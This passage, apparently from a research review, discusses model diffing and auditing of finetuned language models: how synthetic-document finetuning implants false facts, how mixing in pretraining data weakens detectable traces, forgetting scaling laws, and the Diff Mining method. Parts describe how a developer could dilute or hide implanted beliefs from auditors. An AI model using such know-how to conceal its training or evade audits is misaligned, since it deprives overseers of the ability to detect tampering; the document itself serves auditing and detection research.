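Llama's small size may partly explain its loss of belief. When Slocum and colleagues compared models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger ones believed the false facts at least as strongly as smaller ones, with the improvement appearing in the multiple-choice and comparison tests, two of the three components of FFA. But Gemma 3 1B is just as small as Llama 3.2 1B and kept more of its belief, so size can't be the whole explanation.

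A smaller experiment in the same paper more closely resembles the mixing experiment. Slocum and colleagues trained Qwen3 1.7B on 8,000 synthetic documents and varied the amount of pretraining text added to them. For six false facts, they averaged activation differences over 2,000 unrelated web texts and interpreted them with Patchscope and steering. The added text weakened the traces but preserved belief in the facts, as measured by the three tests that make up FFA. This supports the result for Qwen, but it isn't an independent replication, because Minder and Dumas also ran the interpretability experiments for that paper and the model is the same.

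If a belief survives mixing, the model may also reveal it in conversation. Slocum and colleagues found that SDF models often named the implanted fact when asked whether they had any surprising beliefs. They attribute this to the synthetic documents, which use words expressing surprise far more often than web text does. An auditor can use this question to find implanted facts without access to activations, unless the people who generate the documents avoid such words.

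### Fewer documents and blocked directions

Minder and colleagues also tried two ways of weakening the traces without adding text. One was to use fewer synthetic documents, which weakened the false belief as well. Similarly, when Slocum and colleagues cut the number of documents from 40,000 to 8,000, their models mentioned the false fact unprompted much less often, but the false belief was also weaker.

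Training on fewer documents gives the model less chance to learn either the false fact or a general bias towards its subject. Mixing in pretraining data doesn't reduce that chance, but it penalizes the bias, which is why it can weaken the trace more than the belief in some models.

The other was to block the five average differences in the middle layer during finetuning, a technique called concept ablation finetuning. The five vectors come from a first, ordinary round of finetuning. If the columns of $\mathbf U$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the same space, the operation on each activation is

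$$\mathbf h' = \mathbf h - \mathbf U\mathbf U^{\top}\mathbf h.$$

For example, in two dimensions, if the blocked direction is the first axis, an activation of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). The operation also affects the gradients, so training does not reinforce the use of blocked directions in that layer.

This method had a modest effect. Adding 4,000 web pages to the finetuning data had a larger one, even though this method specifically targets the trace. Both experiments used the same three models and, if the footnote is right, the same three facts. Mixing also required neither a first round of finetuning nor any knowledge of where the trace would appear.

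### The causal test at 1:2

The readouts measure how much of the trace ADL can turn into words, which may differ from how much of it the model still uses. Minder and colleagues therefore repeated their causal test on the 1:2 models, replacing the finetuned model's activations with the base model's along the average difference. This raised the loss on the finetuning documents by roughly half as much as it did in the unmixed models.

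They take this as evidence that mixing weakened the trace. The 1:2 models trained for three times as many steps, so they ended up further from the base model. All else equal, pasting in activations from a more distant model should do more harm, but it did less.

At 1:2, the steered text was close to baseline in every model, but the average difference apparently still helped the models predict documents about the false fact. ADL may therefore no longer detect something that is still active inside the model.

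The researchers show no edits along random directions for the 1:2 models, and this reading needs that control. By their own argument, any such replacement should do more general damage in these models, so some of the remaining effect could have nothing to do with the false fact.

The same gap complicates the result on web text. Removing the average difference improved the unmixed Qwen and Llama models' predictions on web pages but made the mixed models' predictions slightly worse. Minder and colleagues suggest that the average difference now reflects the web pages in the training mixture, so removing it takes away something useful. General damage to the model would also make predictions worse, as may have happened in unmixed Gemma. Under either explanation, this test no longer detects the harmful bias that indicated overfitting in the unmixed Qwen and Llama models.

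### Share, training steps and variety

Besides lowering the finetuning share, adding web pages lengthens the training (at eight documents per step, from 5,000 steps at 1:0 to 15,000 at 1:2) and makes the text much more varied. The experiment changes all of these together, so it can't show which of them weakened the traces. Further runs could separate them:

| Run to compare with 1:2 | Documents on the false fact | Other documents | What stays the same | What differs |
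|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer narrow training | 40,000, three times each | None | Steps | Share and variety |
| One other subject | 40,000 | 80,000 on tax law | Share and steps | Variety |
| Smaller mixture | 13,333 | 26,667 web pages | Share and variety | Steps, and the amount about the false fact |

Longer training alone is the least likely explanation. If overfitting causes the traces, three passes through only baking documents should make them stronger. The result at 1:0.1 is also evidence against it, since 10% more training could hardly have such a large effect unless the content of the added text mattered.

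The effect of the finetuning data's share is harder to separate from the effect of the added text's variety. Adding 80,000 documents about tax law would also penalise a model for predicting text about cakes everywhere. But the model could then lower its loss through a bias towards both subjects, and an investigator might find "oven" and "deduction" in the same word list. C4 covers so many subjects that no such bias would help much. The difference matters because a developer may well combine several narrow datasets without adding any general text, and this experiment gives little idea of how readable the traces would then be.

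Repeating documents could also affect the traces. Slocum and colleagues trained models for a fixed number of steps on fewer distinct documents, repeating each one more often. Belief in the more plausible false facts barely fell. For the claim about the "ignore below" comment, it fell from 80% to 50% on open questions when they used 2,000 distinct documents instead of 40,000. A developer can therefore instil some beliefs with a small, repeated set. The study measured belief and not traces, so whether such a set would be easier or harder to detect in a mixture is an open question.

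An auditor might also face much more diluted data than these ratios cover. At 1:2, a third of the documents concern one false fact, whereas a small dataset in a commercial training run could make up a thousandth of the data or less. Diluting 40,000 synthetic documents to even 1% of the data would take 3.96 million web pages and, at eight documents per step, about 500,000 steps, 100 times as many as the unmixed run. Slocum and colleagues already regard the extra training that added pretraining text requires as a drawback at much smaller scales.

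The steady decline for Qwen and Gemma suggests that ADL would find even less at 1%. The belief might not survive either, given what happened to Llama with only 4,000 added pages. Although 2,000 to 10,000 documents have been enough to implant a fact, they made up far more of the training data in those runs than they would among millions of documents.

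## How pretraining data keeps a finetuned model close to its base

In the cake experiments, web text weakened the traces even when it made up only one document in eleven. Research on forgetting suggests that far smaller shares are enough to keep a finetuned model close to its base. But these studies usually measure closeness by the loss on general text, and a model can stay close by that measure while traces of its finetuning remain detectable.

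### A law for forgetting

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured forgetting in 1,500 finetuning runs. They pretrained five models, with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, on a large collection of web text. They then finetuned each model separately on 12 domains, including arXiv papers, Enron emails, GitHub code and Wikipedia. The finetuning sets ranged from 300,000 to 30 million tokens.

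The researchers also varied $p$, the share of pretraining data in the mixture, using values of 0, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% and 5%. Even 5% is less than the smallest share mixed in during the cake experiments, where a ratio of 1:0.1 corresponds to a $p$ of 9%. Unlike the cake experiments, these runs adjusted all the weights instead of using LoRA.

As finetuning goes on, the loss on held-out text from the domain falls and then rises again, because the model starts to memorise its training set. Bethune and colleagues took the model at the lowest point and measured its loss on pretraining text. They fitted this law to the results:

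$$L_{\text{after}} = L_{\text{before}} + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)\,N\big)^{\alpha}} + E.$$

$L_{\text{before}}$ and $L_{\text{after}}$ are the losses on pretraining text before and after finetuning, $D$ is the number of distinct finetuning tokens, and $N$ is the number of parameters. The other five symbols are positive constants, fitted separately for each domain. $A$ sets the size of the forgetting term, $\beta$ sets how fast it grows with more finetuning data, and $\alpha$ sets how fast it shrinks with a larger model. $B$ sets how much the pretraining data reduces forgetting. $D$ is in the numerator because a larger finetuning set takes more steps to reach the lowest point, and the model drifts further during those steps.

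$E$ is a rise in loss that remains however large the model is. It is about 0.05 or 0.06 in every domain, and the researchers attribute it to the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update. Pretraining ends with very small updates, which lower the loss, and finetuning with larger ones undoes some of that reduction. Further training on pretraining data alone would therefore still move the model a little.

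### One per cent of arXiv

For arXiv papers, the fitted constants are $\alpha = 0.74$, $\beta = 0.30$, $A = 1523$, $B = 544$ and $E = 0.06$. At $p = 1\%$, the factor $1 + Bp$ is $1 + 5.44 = 6.44$. The model forgets as if it had 6.44 times as many parameters, and the forgetting term shrinks by a factor of $6.44^{0.74} \approx 4.0$. This factor doesn't depend on the size of the model or of the finetuning set, but the amount of forgetting does. For 30 million finetuning tokens, the law gives these values in nats per token:

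| $p$ | Forgetting term, relative to $p=0$ | 41M parameters | 1.27B parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.62 | 0.049 |
| 0.1% | 73% | 0.45 | 0.035 |
| 0.5% | 38% | 0.23 | 0.018 |
| 1% | 25% | 0.16 | 0.012 |
| 5% | 8% | 0.05 | 0.004 |

The predicted rise in loss also includes $E$. With 1% pretraining data, this rise falls from 0.68 to 0.22 nats for the small model but only from 0.11 to 0.07 nats for the large one, and most of that 0.07 is $E$.

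The same calculation for the other domains gives factors from 2 for Wikipedia to 28 for a set of mathematics problems. Without pretraining data, the mathematics problems also cause much more forgetting. In the small model, mixing in 1% pretraining data cuts the term from 1.76 to 0.06 nats for mathematics and from 0.12 to 0.06 nats for Wikipedia. Pretraining data therefore helps most when the finetuning text differs most from the pretraining text.

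Bethune and colleagues summarise their result by saying that mixing in 1% pretraining data prevents forgetting. Their coefficients imply a smaller effect, with a quarter of the forgetting term remaining for arXiv and half for Wikipedia. The share of pretraining data had little effect on the loss in the finetuning domain. In one run with 1%, the model had trained on only about 600,000 pretraining tokens when it reached its lowest loss.

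The law's mean relative error is 0.49%, and it stayed below 1% when the researchers fitted the law to smaller models and datasets and predicted the larger ones. But these errors are relative to the whole loss, and forgetting is often a small part of it. If the loss is 3 nats, 0.49% is about 0.015 nats, which is more than the largest model's whole forgetting term with 1% pretraining data. The law is therefore good evidence that small shares of pretraining data matter a great deal, but weaker evidence of exactly how much forgetting remains in large models.

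### From loss to divergence

A rise in loss on pretraining text is closely related to the KL divergence between the two models. Let $P_{\text{base}}(x)$ and $P_{\text{ft}}(x)$ be the probabilities that the base and finetuned models give to a whole text $x$. The loss on the text is $-\ln P(x)$, the sum of the losses on its tokens. If the texts are samples from the base model, the expected rise in loss is

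$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{base}}\big[-\ln P_{\text{ft}}(x) + \ln P_{\text{base}}(x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{base}}\left[\ln\frac{P_{\text{base}}(x)}{P_{\text{ft}}(x)}\right] = D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{base}}\,\|\,P_{\text{ft}}).$$

The last step is the definition of the divergence. The base model's loss doesn't change during finetuning, so training on samples from the base model directly reduces the divergence. *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting* (Bansal and Sanghavi, 2025) and *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) both use this argument to justify adding such samples to the finetuning data.

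Real pretraining text doesn't come from the base model. If $P_{\text{real}}$ is the distribution it does come from, the expected rise becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{real}}\left[\ln\frac{P_{\text{base}}(x)}{P_{\text{ft}}(x)}\right] = D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{real}}\,\|\,P_{\text{ft}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{real}}\,\|\,P_{\text{base}}).$$

This difference can be zero or negative even when the two models' predictions differ. Suppose that real recipes call for butter and oil equally often. The base model gives butter 60% and oil 40%, and the finetuned model gives butter 40% and oil 60%. Both models have an average loss of 0.71 nats, so the difference in loss is zero, but the divergence between them is 0.08 nats.

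For a well-trained base model, this gap may be small on average. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) compares the entropy of a model's predictions, which is the loss the model would have if its own probabilities were correct, with its actual loss on pretraining text. The two averages are equal at the end of pretraining in the OLMo 2 and Pythia models. The base model therefore gives real next tokens the same average log-probability as tokens sampled from its own predictions. The finetuned model's average log-probability could still differ between the two kinds of token, so the rise in loss only approximates the divergence.

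### Why a small share goes a long way

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a simplified model whose output is a weighted mix of an old and a new distribution. If the training data is all new, the loss is lowest when the old distribution has zero weight, so training does nothing to preserve it. By the same reasoning, if a share $p$ of the data is old, the loss is lowest when the old distribution has weight $p$.

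If the old distribution is the base model's and the blend applies to whole documents, the finetuned model gives any web page at least $p$ times the probability that the base model gave it. Its loss on the whole page can therefore rise by at most $\ln(1/p)$, which is 4.6 nats for $p = 1\%$. Over 1,024 tokens, the sequence length Bethune and colleagues used, that averages 0.0045 nats per token. Without pretraining data, there is no such limit.

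Real models do worse than this ideal, as the 0.16 nats in the table shows, but the argument explains how 1% pretraining data can keep a model so close to its base. The context soon rules out finetuning text, as it does at 1:2, so nearly all of the 4.6 nats should fall on the opening tokens, which ADL reads. An average over the whole page would make the model look almost unchanged.

### A shift in a rare token

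A trace can also be spread evenly over every position and still barely affect the divergence. Suppose the base model gives the token "ganache" a probability of one in a million in every context, and finetuning on text about cakes raises its logit by 2 everywhere without changing the other logits.

Its probability rises by a factor of about $e^2 = 7.4$, to 7.4 in a million. Because probabilities have to sum to one, all other tokens lose a tiny fraction of theirs. With $q = 0.000001$ for the original probability, the divergence is

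$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{base}}\,\|\,P_{\text{ft}}) = \ln\big(1+q(e^2-1)\big) - 2q \approx q(e^2-3) \approx 0.0000044 \text{ nats}.$$

The logarithm comes from the slight drop in all the probabilities, and $-2q$ comes from the rise in the one token's probability. A hundred baking words with the same shift would bring the total to about 0.00044 nats, far less than the 0.012 nats that remain in the arXiv example for the largest model at 1%.

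An investigator who sampled text from both models would find "ganache" about seven times per million tokens in the finetuned model's text and about once in the base model's, a difference that is easy to miss. If tokens were ranked by average logit change, though, the word would come first unless another token's logit had risen by more than 2. This ranking, unlike the divergence, does not weight each change by the token's probability. *Diff Mining* (2026) uses such logit changes.

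Common shortcuts for computing the divergence would miss the word. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) estimates the divergence from the 20 most probable tokens at each position and finds the positions where two models disagree most, after adjusting for how uncertain both are. These positions revealed formatting differences, such as headings in one model where the other used bold type, but the method did not uncover more interesting differences in behaviour. A high divergence can therefore come from stylistic differences that reveal little about the purpose of the finetuning.

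### Which text keeps the model close

Training on added text pulls a model towards that text, which brings it closer to its base only if the base model already predicts the text well. Developers often can't choose such text, because companies that release model weights rarely release the pretraining data.

Marek and colleagues tested this by finetuning Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge. Ordinary finetuning reduced accuracy, and also training Llama to predict text from the pretraining data of a different model, OLMo 3, reduced it further. Penalizing divergence from the base model's predictions on the same OLMo text almost eliminated the forgetting.

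The researchers suggest that the OLMo text gave the model a second new distribution to learn, whereas the penalty only discouraged changes to its predictions. The Llama model that lost its cake trace at 1:0.1 is the same size and from the same family, and the text added to its training data, C4, is not known to match Llama's pretraining data. Training on C4 may therefore have moved that model toward another new distribution instead of keeping it close to its base. This could help explain why its belief in the false facts also weakened, but nobody has measured the divergence in those runs.

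Researchers can avoid the mismatch by using text sampled from the base model itself, which they generate by prompting the model with only the start-of-text token. Marek and colleagues found that divergence penalties worked equally well on these samples and on the OLMo text. When Bansal and Sanghavi finetuned OLMo 1B on mathematics, they got better results with samples than with actual pretraining data.

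A model's capacity limits how much it can learn from finetuning without losing what it learned in pretraining. Marek and colleagues pretrained a model of only 6 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, and it could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English, however strong the penalty was. A model with the usual amount of pretraining for its size improved at Spanish without getting worse at English.

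Mixing in chat data can also make a model less like its base. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to make biased clinical decisions, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis because the patient is a woman. They compared six pairs of training recipes, each with and without an equal amount of chat data. In every pair, the chat data made it easier for a language model to tell the finetuned model's reasoning on maths problems from the base model's. After training with one heavily formatted chat dataset, 11.1% of answers contained bulleted lists, compared with 1.5% for the base model. A Patchscope test like the one in ADL had found almost no trace in the unmixed models, so the chat data changed the models' style even though there was almost no trace to hide.

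Wang and colleagues moved finetuned models closer to their base by averaging the two models' weights after training. In one organism with an age bias, the bias was as strong as before when the base model made up 20% of the average, and it fell below their threshold only when that share reached 40%. For LoRA, averaging scales down the added weights, which to a first approximation shortens the activation difference without changing its direction. Because ADL rescales the difference before reading it, averaging might bring a model closer to its base without making a trace less readable.

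Adding general text can also help a model learn the finetuning task itself, so developers have reason to do it even when they aren't trying to hide the finetuning or prevent forgetting. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) trained models with 150 million parameters on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. Adding web text lowered the loss on the target task as much as using up to 1.87 times as much target data would have. It helped much less if most of the target data had already appeared during pretraining. In 8-billion-parameter models, replaying general data improved web navigation by up to 4.5% and answers to questions in Basque by 2%.

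Mixing in pretraining data may help less when the finetuning data teaches false facts. Web pages seldom contradict a lesson in Basque, but many real recipes contradict a false oven temperature by giving the usual one. The benefit Kotha and Liang found is therefore compatible with the diluted cake models' weaker beliefs.

### Measured divergences

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) predict forgetting from the divergence between the base and finetuned models, which they measure on the new task instead of on general text. They finetuned Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, then tested its older abilities. Models that diverged more on the new task forgot more. A curve fitted to the divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.71$), and for 96% in a small image-classification experiment. For the same gain on the new task,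 reinforcement learning led to less divergence and less forgetting than supervised finetuning.

The relationship is less reliable elsewhere. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, with only six data points per combination of model and task.

Mixing in pretraining data should also weaken the trace of finetuning. A model that has learned to answer "450" to questions about cakes must still differ from its base on that subject, whether or not its training data included web pages. But Bethune and colleagues found that a small share of pretraining data cut forgetting severalfold while hardly affecting the loss on the finetuning domain. Two models could therefore perform equally well on the new task but have forgotten very different amounts of what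 they learned in pretraining.

Published divergences are also hard to compare because researchers measure them at different token positions and sometimes with different formulas. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) computes the KL divergence only for the first token of the answer. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) measures divergence across whole answers written by a model after reinforcement learning. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model's distribution with the average of the two. This divergence is symmetric and can't exceed $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, so a few extreme positions can't dominate the average over positions. It would also hide a shift in rare tokens, because it weights tokens by their probabilities, as KL does.

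### Target data in pretraining

A developer can also do the reverse and add some of the later training data to the pretraining set, which has an effect that doesn't show up in the loss at first. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained models in three stages. A 135-million-parameter model trained first on about 10 billion tokens of C4, then on texts about music, and finally on texts about chemistry, which made it forget some of the music. The researchers varied how much of the music data also appeared in the first stage, from none to one complete pass.

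All the models trained on music until they stopped improving. Right after this stage, their losses on music were nearly the same, regardless of how much of the music data they had seen during pretraining. After the chemistry stage, the models that had seen more of the music data during pretraining had retained more of it.

These models had also trained on more music text in total, so Feng and colleagues ran a second test in which every model trained on the music data exactly once, split between pretraining and the music stage. Moving more of the music data into pretraining now raised the loss after the music stage, but the models still retained more after training on chemistry. The benefit therefore comes at least partly from the timing. The general pattern held for other data combinations and for models with 1 billion parameters. Adding 1% of C4 to the music stage helped further in the smaller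 models, but less clearly in the larger ones.

Feng and colleagues explain the result with a small linear network that they can analyse exactly. Early exposure lets the network form features that serve only the target data. Later training on another subject doesn't use these features, so it leaves them unchanged. Without early exposure, the network has to adapt features that other tasks also use, and later training overwrites them. It is an open question whether large language models work this way, because the experiments measured losses and did not look for such features.

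Early exposure also makes model diffing less informative. If the pretraining data included some of the baking documents, the base model would already have learned part of the false advice. Subtracting its activations from the finetuned model's would then remove some of the information the investigator is looking for, so a weak trace would be poor evidence of how firmly the finetuned model holds the belief.

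## Reading diluted finetuning from output scores: Diff Mining

Finetuning can raise the logits of baking words in every context and still leave a model's predictions on web text almost unchanged, because those words remain rare. *Diff Mining*, by Greg Kocher, Robert West, Clément Dumas and Julian Minder, describes a way to find such shifts using only the logits that the original and finetuned models produce on ordinary text, without their activations. On cake models diluted with pretraining text, the method produced more relevant tokens than ADL at every ratio from 1:0 to 1:2.

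### Counting the tokens that rise most

Both models read the same texts. At each position, they give a logit to every token that could come next, and Kocher and colleagues subtract one from the other:

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{ft}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{base}}(x).$$

Here $x$ is the text so far, which they call the context, and $v$ is a candidate for the next token. In each context they take the $K$ tokens whose logits rose most. Calling this set $S^{(n,t)}$ for the first $t$ tokens of text $n$, they count how many of these sets each token belongs to:

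$$s(v) = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{1}\left[v\in S^{(n,t)}\right].$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the token is in the set and 0 if it isn't. The output is a list of the $K$ tokens with the highest counts.

With invented differences, three contexts and $K=2$, the calculation looks like this:

| Text so far | "oven" | "batter" | ".CompareTag" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The match ended | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
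| Shares fell after | 1.0 | 1.1 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| Her new album | 1.3 | 0.4 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| Times in the top two | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Ranking by count puts "oven" first. Ranking by average would put ".CompareTag", a fragment of code, ahead of it (1.6 against about 1.2 for "oven") because of one large jump. On real models, Kocher and colleagues found that ranking tokens by their mean or median difference gave noisy results or none. Large jumps could explain why the mean failed, but they hardly affect a median, so the median's failure must have another cause.

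The count depends only on the order of the differences, so it works as well with log-probabilities, which some commercial services return instead of logits. A token's log-probability is its logit minus a constant shared by all tokens in that context, so the order doesn't change. Differences between plain probabilities would give a different order, with common words at the top and a word like "ganache" far down.

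The paper also tries a looser count, which includes every context where a token's logit rises at all. This count picked out relevant tokens in a model with 52 planted biases, but unlike the top-$K$ count, it can change when a constant is added to all of the finetuned model's logits. Adding 5, for example, would turn many negative differences positive without changing the model's predictions.

### Thirty thousand contexts

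The recommended settings are $N=1000$ texts, the first $T=30$ tokens of each, and $K=100$. That makes 30,000 contexts, each of which contributes 100 entries. Qwen3's vocabulary has about 152,000 tokens, so if every context picked its 100 entries at random, a given token would appear about

$$30{,}000\times\frac{100}{152{,}000}\approx 20$$

times. In the paper's example of a cake model, the top token is "Technique", which appears in 20.1% of contexts. At the recommended settings that is about 6,000 times, or 300 times as often as chance would predict.

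Uniform chance is a very weak baseline, though, because finetuning doesn't raise logits at random. A token that rises in one context tends to rise in others, particularly when the contexts come from the same text. Tokens unrelated to the subject can therefore reach high counts. In the list for the cat-loving model, ".CompareTag" appears in 7.5% of contexts, over 100 times the chance rate, though it has nothing to do with cats. "Cats" appears in only 11.7%.

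Individual tokens show the same thing. In a cake model built on Qwen3 1.7B, finetuning raised the logit of "cake" in 29,862 of 30,000 contexts, by 2.94 on average. It also raised the logit of "Applied" in 20,179 of them, by 0.67. The list from a copy of the same base model finetuned on something else would be a better baseline. The paper has no such control for the cake model, but its lists for other kinds of finetuning look very different, which is some evidence that the lists depend on the training data.

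The cake list also has fewer words about cakes than one might expect. Its English entries include "professionalism", "Precision", "sophistic", "Frozen" and "Revolutionary". "Cake" isn't among the English tokens in the top 20, even though its logit rises almost everywhere, so in most contexts at least 100 other tokens apparently rise more (assuming both results come from the same model). The style of the synthetic documents probably explains this. One of them is the syllabus of a baking seminar on "precision and technique", which often mentions revolutionary methods. An investigator would learn from this list that the finetuning data concerned some professional technique, but would have to infer baking from the few words that point to it.

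The list can't contain the false facts themselves. "Frozen" hints at the one about butter, but the Qwen tokenizer splits "450" into single digits, and a raised "4" means nothing by itself. The relevance grader is also instructed to mark trivial number tokens as irrelevant. But once an investigator suspects baking, they can ask both models how hot the oven should be.

Other kinds of finetuning produce token lists that are just as easy to recognise. A model trained to hide the word "smile" gives "photographers" and "selfies" in 51.8% of contexts, though several tokens that begin with a dash rank equally high or higher. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek R1's reasoning, the top tokens include "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Okay". R1's reasoning covers many subjects, so broad training can also leave a readable trace if it changes how a model writes. ADL had found no clear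 trace of chat training, which is similarly broad, but nobody seems to have run both methods on the same broadly finetuned model.

### Separating several subjects

If a model has learned about both cakes and code, the counting method mixes words from both topics in one list. Kocher and colleagues therefore also use non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), a standard technique for sorting documents by topic. It relies on baking words tending to rise together in some contexts and coding words in others.

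They build a matrix $\mathbf M$ with one row per context and one column per token. Each row keeps the logit differences of its $K$ most raised tokens and has zeros everywhere else. NMF then looks for two much smaller matrices, with no negative entries, whose product is close to $\mathbf M$. With four contexts and the tokens "oven", "batter", "script" and "code", it could work out exactly:

$$\begin{bmatrix}4&2&0&0\\2&1&0&0\\0&0&3&3\\0&0&1&1\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}2&0\\1&0\\0&3\\0&1\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}2&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

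The rows of the last matrix are the topics, one with the baking words and one with the coding words. The matrix before it gives each topic's strength in each context. Real data doesn't factorize this neatly, so the algorithm starts from a rough guess and adjusts the two matrices in turn to reduce the squared error. An optional penalty makes it less likely to assign the same token to several topics.

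The test model had learned both the false baking advice and the false claim that reviewers skip code marked "ignore below". Kocher and colleagues asked for five topics:

| Topic | Examples of its top tokens | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Cake", "culinary", "Bakery", the Chinese word for baking | Baking documents |
| 2 | "Script", "Code", "Source", "guard", "Track" | Code documents |
| 3 | "ATERIAL", "ENTION", "PLICATION" | Headings in capitals |
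| 4 | "oration", "igation", "ulado" | English and Portuguese word endings |
| 5 | Unrelated capitalised words | Shared spacing and capitalisation |

Only two of the five topics are about a subject. The coding words include "Guard", which fits the many invented companies in the synthetic documents, such as CodeGuard and PulseGuard. "Cake" also appears in the code and headings topics.

NMF separated the two subjects, which the single list can't do. But the experiment covered only one model, and the investigators knew in advance what they were looking for. The user chooses the number of topics, and someone who expected every topic to match a subject might waste time on "oration" and "igation". The experiment also didn't mix in pretraining text. NMF might be particularly useful when the data is mixed, since it could put whatever the web pages changed in one topic and the baking words in another.

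### The test from 1:0 to 1:2

Kocher and colleagues tested dilution on the cake models built on Qwen3 1.7B, whose finetuning data ranged from only synthetic documents to a mix with twice as much pretraining text as synthetic text. They ran Diff Mining and ADL on each model and, much as in the ADL paper, compared the two methods by token relevance and by the grades an interpretability agent earned using each method's token list.

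Diff Mining beat ADL on both measures at every ratio. The paper calls the lead significant and shows it as two curves, each with a band one standard deviation wide, but doesn't report a statistical test. Its relevance scores aren't comparable with those Minder and colleagues report for ADL, because it averages the grader's three passes, which is more lenient than the ADL paper's rule of counting a token only if the grader marks it as relevant all three times.

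The agent's instructions make its grade depend heavily on the token list, so if the models' replies suggest one explanation and the tokens another, the agent has to go with the tokens. That makes sense for testing a method, but an auditor shouldn't follow it as a rule, because a model recommending 450°F when asked is better evidence than "Precision" appearing in a list.

The result is a narrow but important test of the idea that mixing hides finetuning. The traces that ADL lost in Qwen were still there at a 1:2 ratio, where two thirds of the documents had nothing to do with cakes, and Diff Mining, a simpler method with less access, could read them. The test stops at that ratio, so it doesn't show how much further the data could be diluted before Diff Mining failed too.

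### How much text it takes

Kocher and colleagues tested the three settings on the cake model at 1:0.5, changing one at a time and keeping the other two at their recommended values. Each point averages 15 relevance scores and 12 grades for the agent.

| Setting | Values tested | Results are good from about |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens kept per context ($K$) | 5 to 5,000 | 100 |
| Positions per text ($T$) | 1 to 200 | 10 |
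| Number of texts ($N$) | 10 to 3,000 | A few hundred |

Diff Mining needs little tuning, which matters when an investigator has no known answer to tune against. The recommended run also takes little compute, since each model processes only 1,000 short passages.

A mixed model should favor baking most in the opening tokens, which are the only ones ADL reads. But Diff Mining still worked well with $T = 200$ positions per text, when the first ten made up only a twentieth of the contexts, so the raised tokens probably stay raised well into texts that are obviously about something else. Repeating this at 1:2 would be worthwhile, because the web text has had more chance to remove the effect there.

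### What the added web text leaves behind

Mixing in pretraining text lowered the share of baking tokens, as expected, but in many of the models it also produced more tokens related to pornography. Kocher and colleagues suggest this is partly because web text contains a lot of slang and vulgar language. They also suggest that such words may have been suppressed in the base model, which had already learned to follow instructions, and that further training on raw web pages brings them back. They don't count these tokens, so it's hard to tell how large the effect is or whether it grows steadily with the mixing ratio.

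This fits the result of the causal test on ADL at 1:2, where Minder and colleagues suspected that the average difference had begun to reflect the web pages. Training on the added data is also finetuning. If the base model is a chat model, training it on C4 shifts it towards C4, and an investigator can see part of that shift.

Vulgar tokens in a list are therefore a clue that a chat model was trained on raw web text, but an auditor can't learn anything about the rest of the data from them. Because the list has a fixed length, each vulgar token may also displace a baking word. An auditor who didn't know about the effect could easily conclude that the model had been trained for pornography.

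The auditor could deal with this fairly simply by finetuning a copy of the base model on web text alone and comparing the suspect model with that copy. What both models learned from web pages would mostly cancel out, leaving the baking words. The auditor would have to guess roughly what kind of text the developer had used, and nobody seems to have tried this method. A developer could also avoid the problem by mixing in text sampled from the base model, since such text contains few words that the base model avoids.

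### How far the comparison with ADL goes

The main weakness of the dilution test is that it covers one false subject and one small model.

Qwen was also the only model in the original mixing experiment for which ADL still found some relevant tokens at every ratio. Llama would have been a harder and more informative test, because ADL's trace disappeared there at 1:0.1. Kocher and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation is limited and that using other agents and graders would make it more robust.

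The comparison also used a weak version of ADL. Its tokens came from the logit lens, although Patchscope had done better in the ADL paper, and the original agent had received both kinds of token as well as steered text. With all three, ADL would probably have come closer to Diff Mining. It might still have done worse at the higher ratios, because agents given all three had also done badly at 1:1.

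It isn't obvious why logits should work so much better. If finetuning leaves the unembedding matrix $\mathbf W_U$ unchanged, the average logit difference is

$$\overline{\Delta} = \mathbf W_U\;\overline{\left(\operatorname{norm}(\mathbf h^{\text{ft}}_L)-\operatorname{norm}(\mathbf h^{\text{base}}_L)\right)},$$

where $L$ is the last layer and the bars are averages over contexts. This is almost the same calculation as ADL's logit lens, moved from the middle of the model to the end. Minder and colleagues had already found that the share of relevant tokens rises towards the last layer, so some of the advantage may come from there. But ranking by the average logit difference gave poor results, so the counting must matter as well. Kocher and colleagues mention that one could put the logit lens or Patchscope into the first stage of their method and keep the count. Doing that at the middle layer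 would show how much of the improvement comes from counting alone.

Diff Mining needs the base model's logits, and the base and finetuned models must share a tokenizer so that their scores refer to the same tokens. Services that return only the five most probable tokens are also a problem, because the two models' lists may barely overlap, and neither will include a word that finetuning made more likely but that is still rare.

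### Sampling from an amplified difference

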